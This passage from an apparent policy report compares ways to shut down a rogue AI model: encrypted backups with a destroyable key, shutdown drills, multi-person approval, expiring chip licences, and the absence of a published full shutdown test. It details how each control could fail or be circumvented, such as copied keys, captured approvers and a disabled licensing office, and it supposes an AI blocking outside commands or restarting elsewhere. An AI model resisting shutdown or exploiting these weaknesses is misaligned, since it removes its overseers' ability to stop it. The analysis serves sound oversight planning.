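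The technique works only if every copy of the key is destroyed. The key is only about 32 bytes long, and anyone who sees it can copy it in seconds, so an outsider could never be sure that the developer had destroyed the last copy. Losing the key by accident would also make the backups unreadable. The weights must normally be decrypted for the model to run, so destroying the key would not stop a running copy or disable one that someone had already taken in readable form.

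#### Shutdown drills

Drills would reveal forgotten copies, failover that nobody had disabled, and staff who lacked the necessary permissions. Drills need no new technology. The direct cost is lost computing, about $93,000 for a two-hour stop in the $100 million, 90-day training run from the earlier example. Stopping a public service costs more, because customers may leave or suffer harm.

A company could limit the disruption from a shutdown drill by stopping one site at a time, but the other sites are supposed to pick up the work, so the drill would leave open the most important question, whether the company can stop them all at once. Drills don't create a shutdown switch that an attacker could take over, but their results would still be sensitive because they would show how a shutdown could fail.

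#### Control shared among several people

Requiring several people to approve a shutdown makes it harder for an attacker to trigger one, but could delay it if some of them are asleep or abroad. Suppose each approver has a 90 per cent chance of being available in time and a 5 per cent chance of being under an attacker's control.

| Who must approve | Chance that enough people are available | Chance that an attacker can trigger a shutdown |
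|---|---|---|
| One person with no deputy | 90% | 5% |
| Any one of five | Over 99.9% | 23% |
| Any three of five | 99% | 0.1% |
| All five | 59% | Practically zero |

Requiring approval from any three of five people is better in both respects than relying on one person. This again assumes the five are independent of one another. If they all approve orders through the same software, a single flaw in it could give an attacker control of the switch.

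Banks and militaries have long used shared control for vaults and nuclear weapons, and it has few drawbacks beyond the need for training and slower decisions. The rules should probably differ by action. One engineer might be allowed to pause a model, since a mistaken pause is easy to reverse, while restarting it after an alarm or deleting its weights would need several people.

Rival governments could share control too. Hendrycks and colleagues mention "joint off-switches" as a way for states to stop each other's AI projects without attacking them. Each state would have to trust that the other wouldn't use the switch to win a commercial advantage. Requiring both to agree to a shutdown would prevent this, but would also let either one block the shutdown of its own project.

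#### Chips that need renewed authorisation

The Center for a New American Security proposed a chip that would stop working when its operating licence ran out. This could shut down a rogue AI even if it had blocked all outside commands, and a copy of its weights would be no use without a licensed chip to run them on.

Shorter licences would stop a dangerous system sooner but make legitimate services more vulnerable to outages at the office that issues them. With a 30-day licence, a dangerous system could run for up to 30 days after officials refused to renew its licence, or 15 days on average. With a one-hour licence, it would stop within an hour, but so would every legitimate service if the office went offline for more than an hour. A saboteur could then stop thousands of datacentres by disabling one office. Backup offices would reduce this risk, but each would need the power to issue licences,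 and that power could be stolen from any of them.

Axios reports that existing versions of the technology still need hardening. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* gives its lowest rating to controls built into chips and its highest to datacentre-level controls, among which it includes chip kill switches. These ratings are compatible if the hard part is making controls that still work when the chip's owner is trying to break them. A cooperative operator could already cut off its own chips, whereas a hostile one would have physical access to the hardware for years.

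Making the chips would be expensive. Buyers might also refuse them, since few governments would want a foreign country to be able to switch off their computers. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, argued in 2025 that building kill switches into chips would help hackers. Nvidia has a commercial interest in opposing kill switches, but of the four measures, this one would give a successful attacker the most power.

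| Measure | Maturity | Main cost | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory with encrypted backups | Usable now | Staff time and care of the key | The locations of the copies and, with the key, the model |
| Shutdown drills | Usable now | Lost computing and service | Knowledge of how a shutdown might fail |
| Shared control | Long established elsewhere | Slower decisions | A shutdown, after capturing several people or their shared software |
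| Expiring chip licences | Needs much more development | New chips and international agreement | The power to stop every licensed chip, or to license a rogue AI's chips |

The first three measures are cheap enough for developers to adopt now, but they would help an outside authority only if the developer cooperated. Chip licences could work without the developer's consent, so they are worth developing despite the danger. Starting with chips in a few large datacentres, where staff could replace a faulty lock, would be safer than putting an untested switch in every chip sold.

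### Whether anyone has tested a full shutdown

No developer or government appears to have published the results of a full shutdown test, one that stopped every running copy of a major model, including those held by cloud partners, and checked that none restarted. Companies may have run such tests privately. The nearest real example is the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, which showed that a developer can end all customer access to a model within hours. But the models did not resist, and Anthropic was free to keep using its own copies of the weights.

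Large internet companies practise keeping their services running when part of their infrastructure fails. Facebook's owner, Meta, has for years run "storm" drills, in which it takes a service, a datacentre or a whole region offline to check that everything else keeps working. On 4 October 2021 the company accidentally took its own services offline when a command during routine maintenance disconnected all its datacentres from each other. A program that should have blocked the command had a fault.

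Facebook was offline for about six hours. The failure also disabled the tools engineers normally use to repair the network, so they had to go to the datacentres, where security measures against intruders slowed them down. Meta said the storm drills had helped it restart services without overloading its systems, but that it had never practised losing the whole network. The accident suggests that stopping everything can be quick, and that an untested shutdown may be hard to reverse. It is weaker evidence about shutting down an AI system, because the servers themselves kept running and nothing was trying to restart them elsewhere.

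Governments seem to be at an even earlier stage. *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge*, an October 2026 opinion article in Police1, asks who can authorise emergency access to a datacentre and who would know which services depend on it. It recommends that police, firefighters, operators and federal agencies settle these questions in advance. Local police who lack those answers for an ordinary emergency are unlikely to have them for a rogue AI.

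A developer could first practise shutdown on a model it is about to retire. Few customers would still depend on the model, but its copies would probably be in many of the same places as a current model's. The company could order every copy shut down, have a separate team look for any still running, and publish how long each step took. It would then learn whether its inventory of copies was complete before having to rely on that inventory in an emergency.
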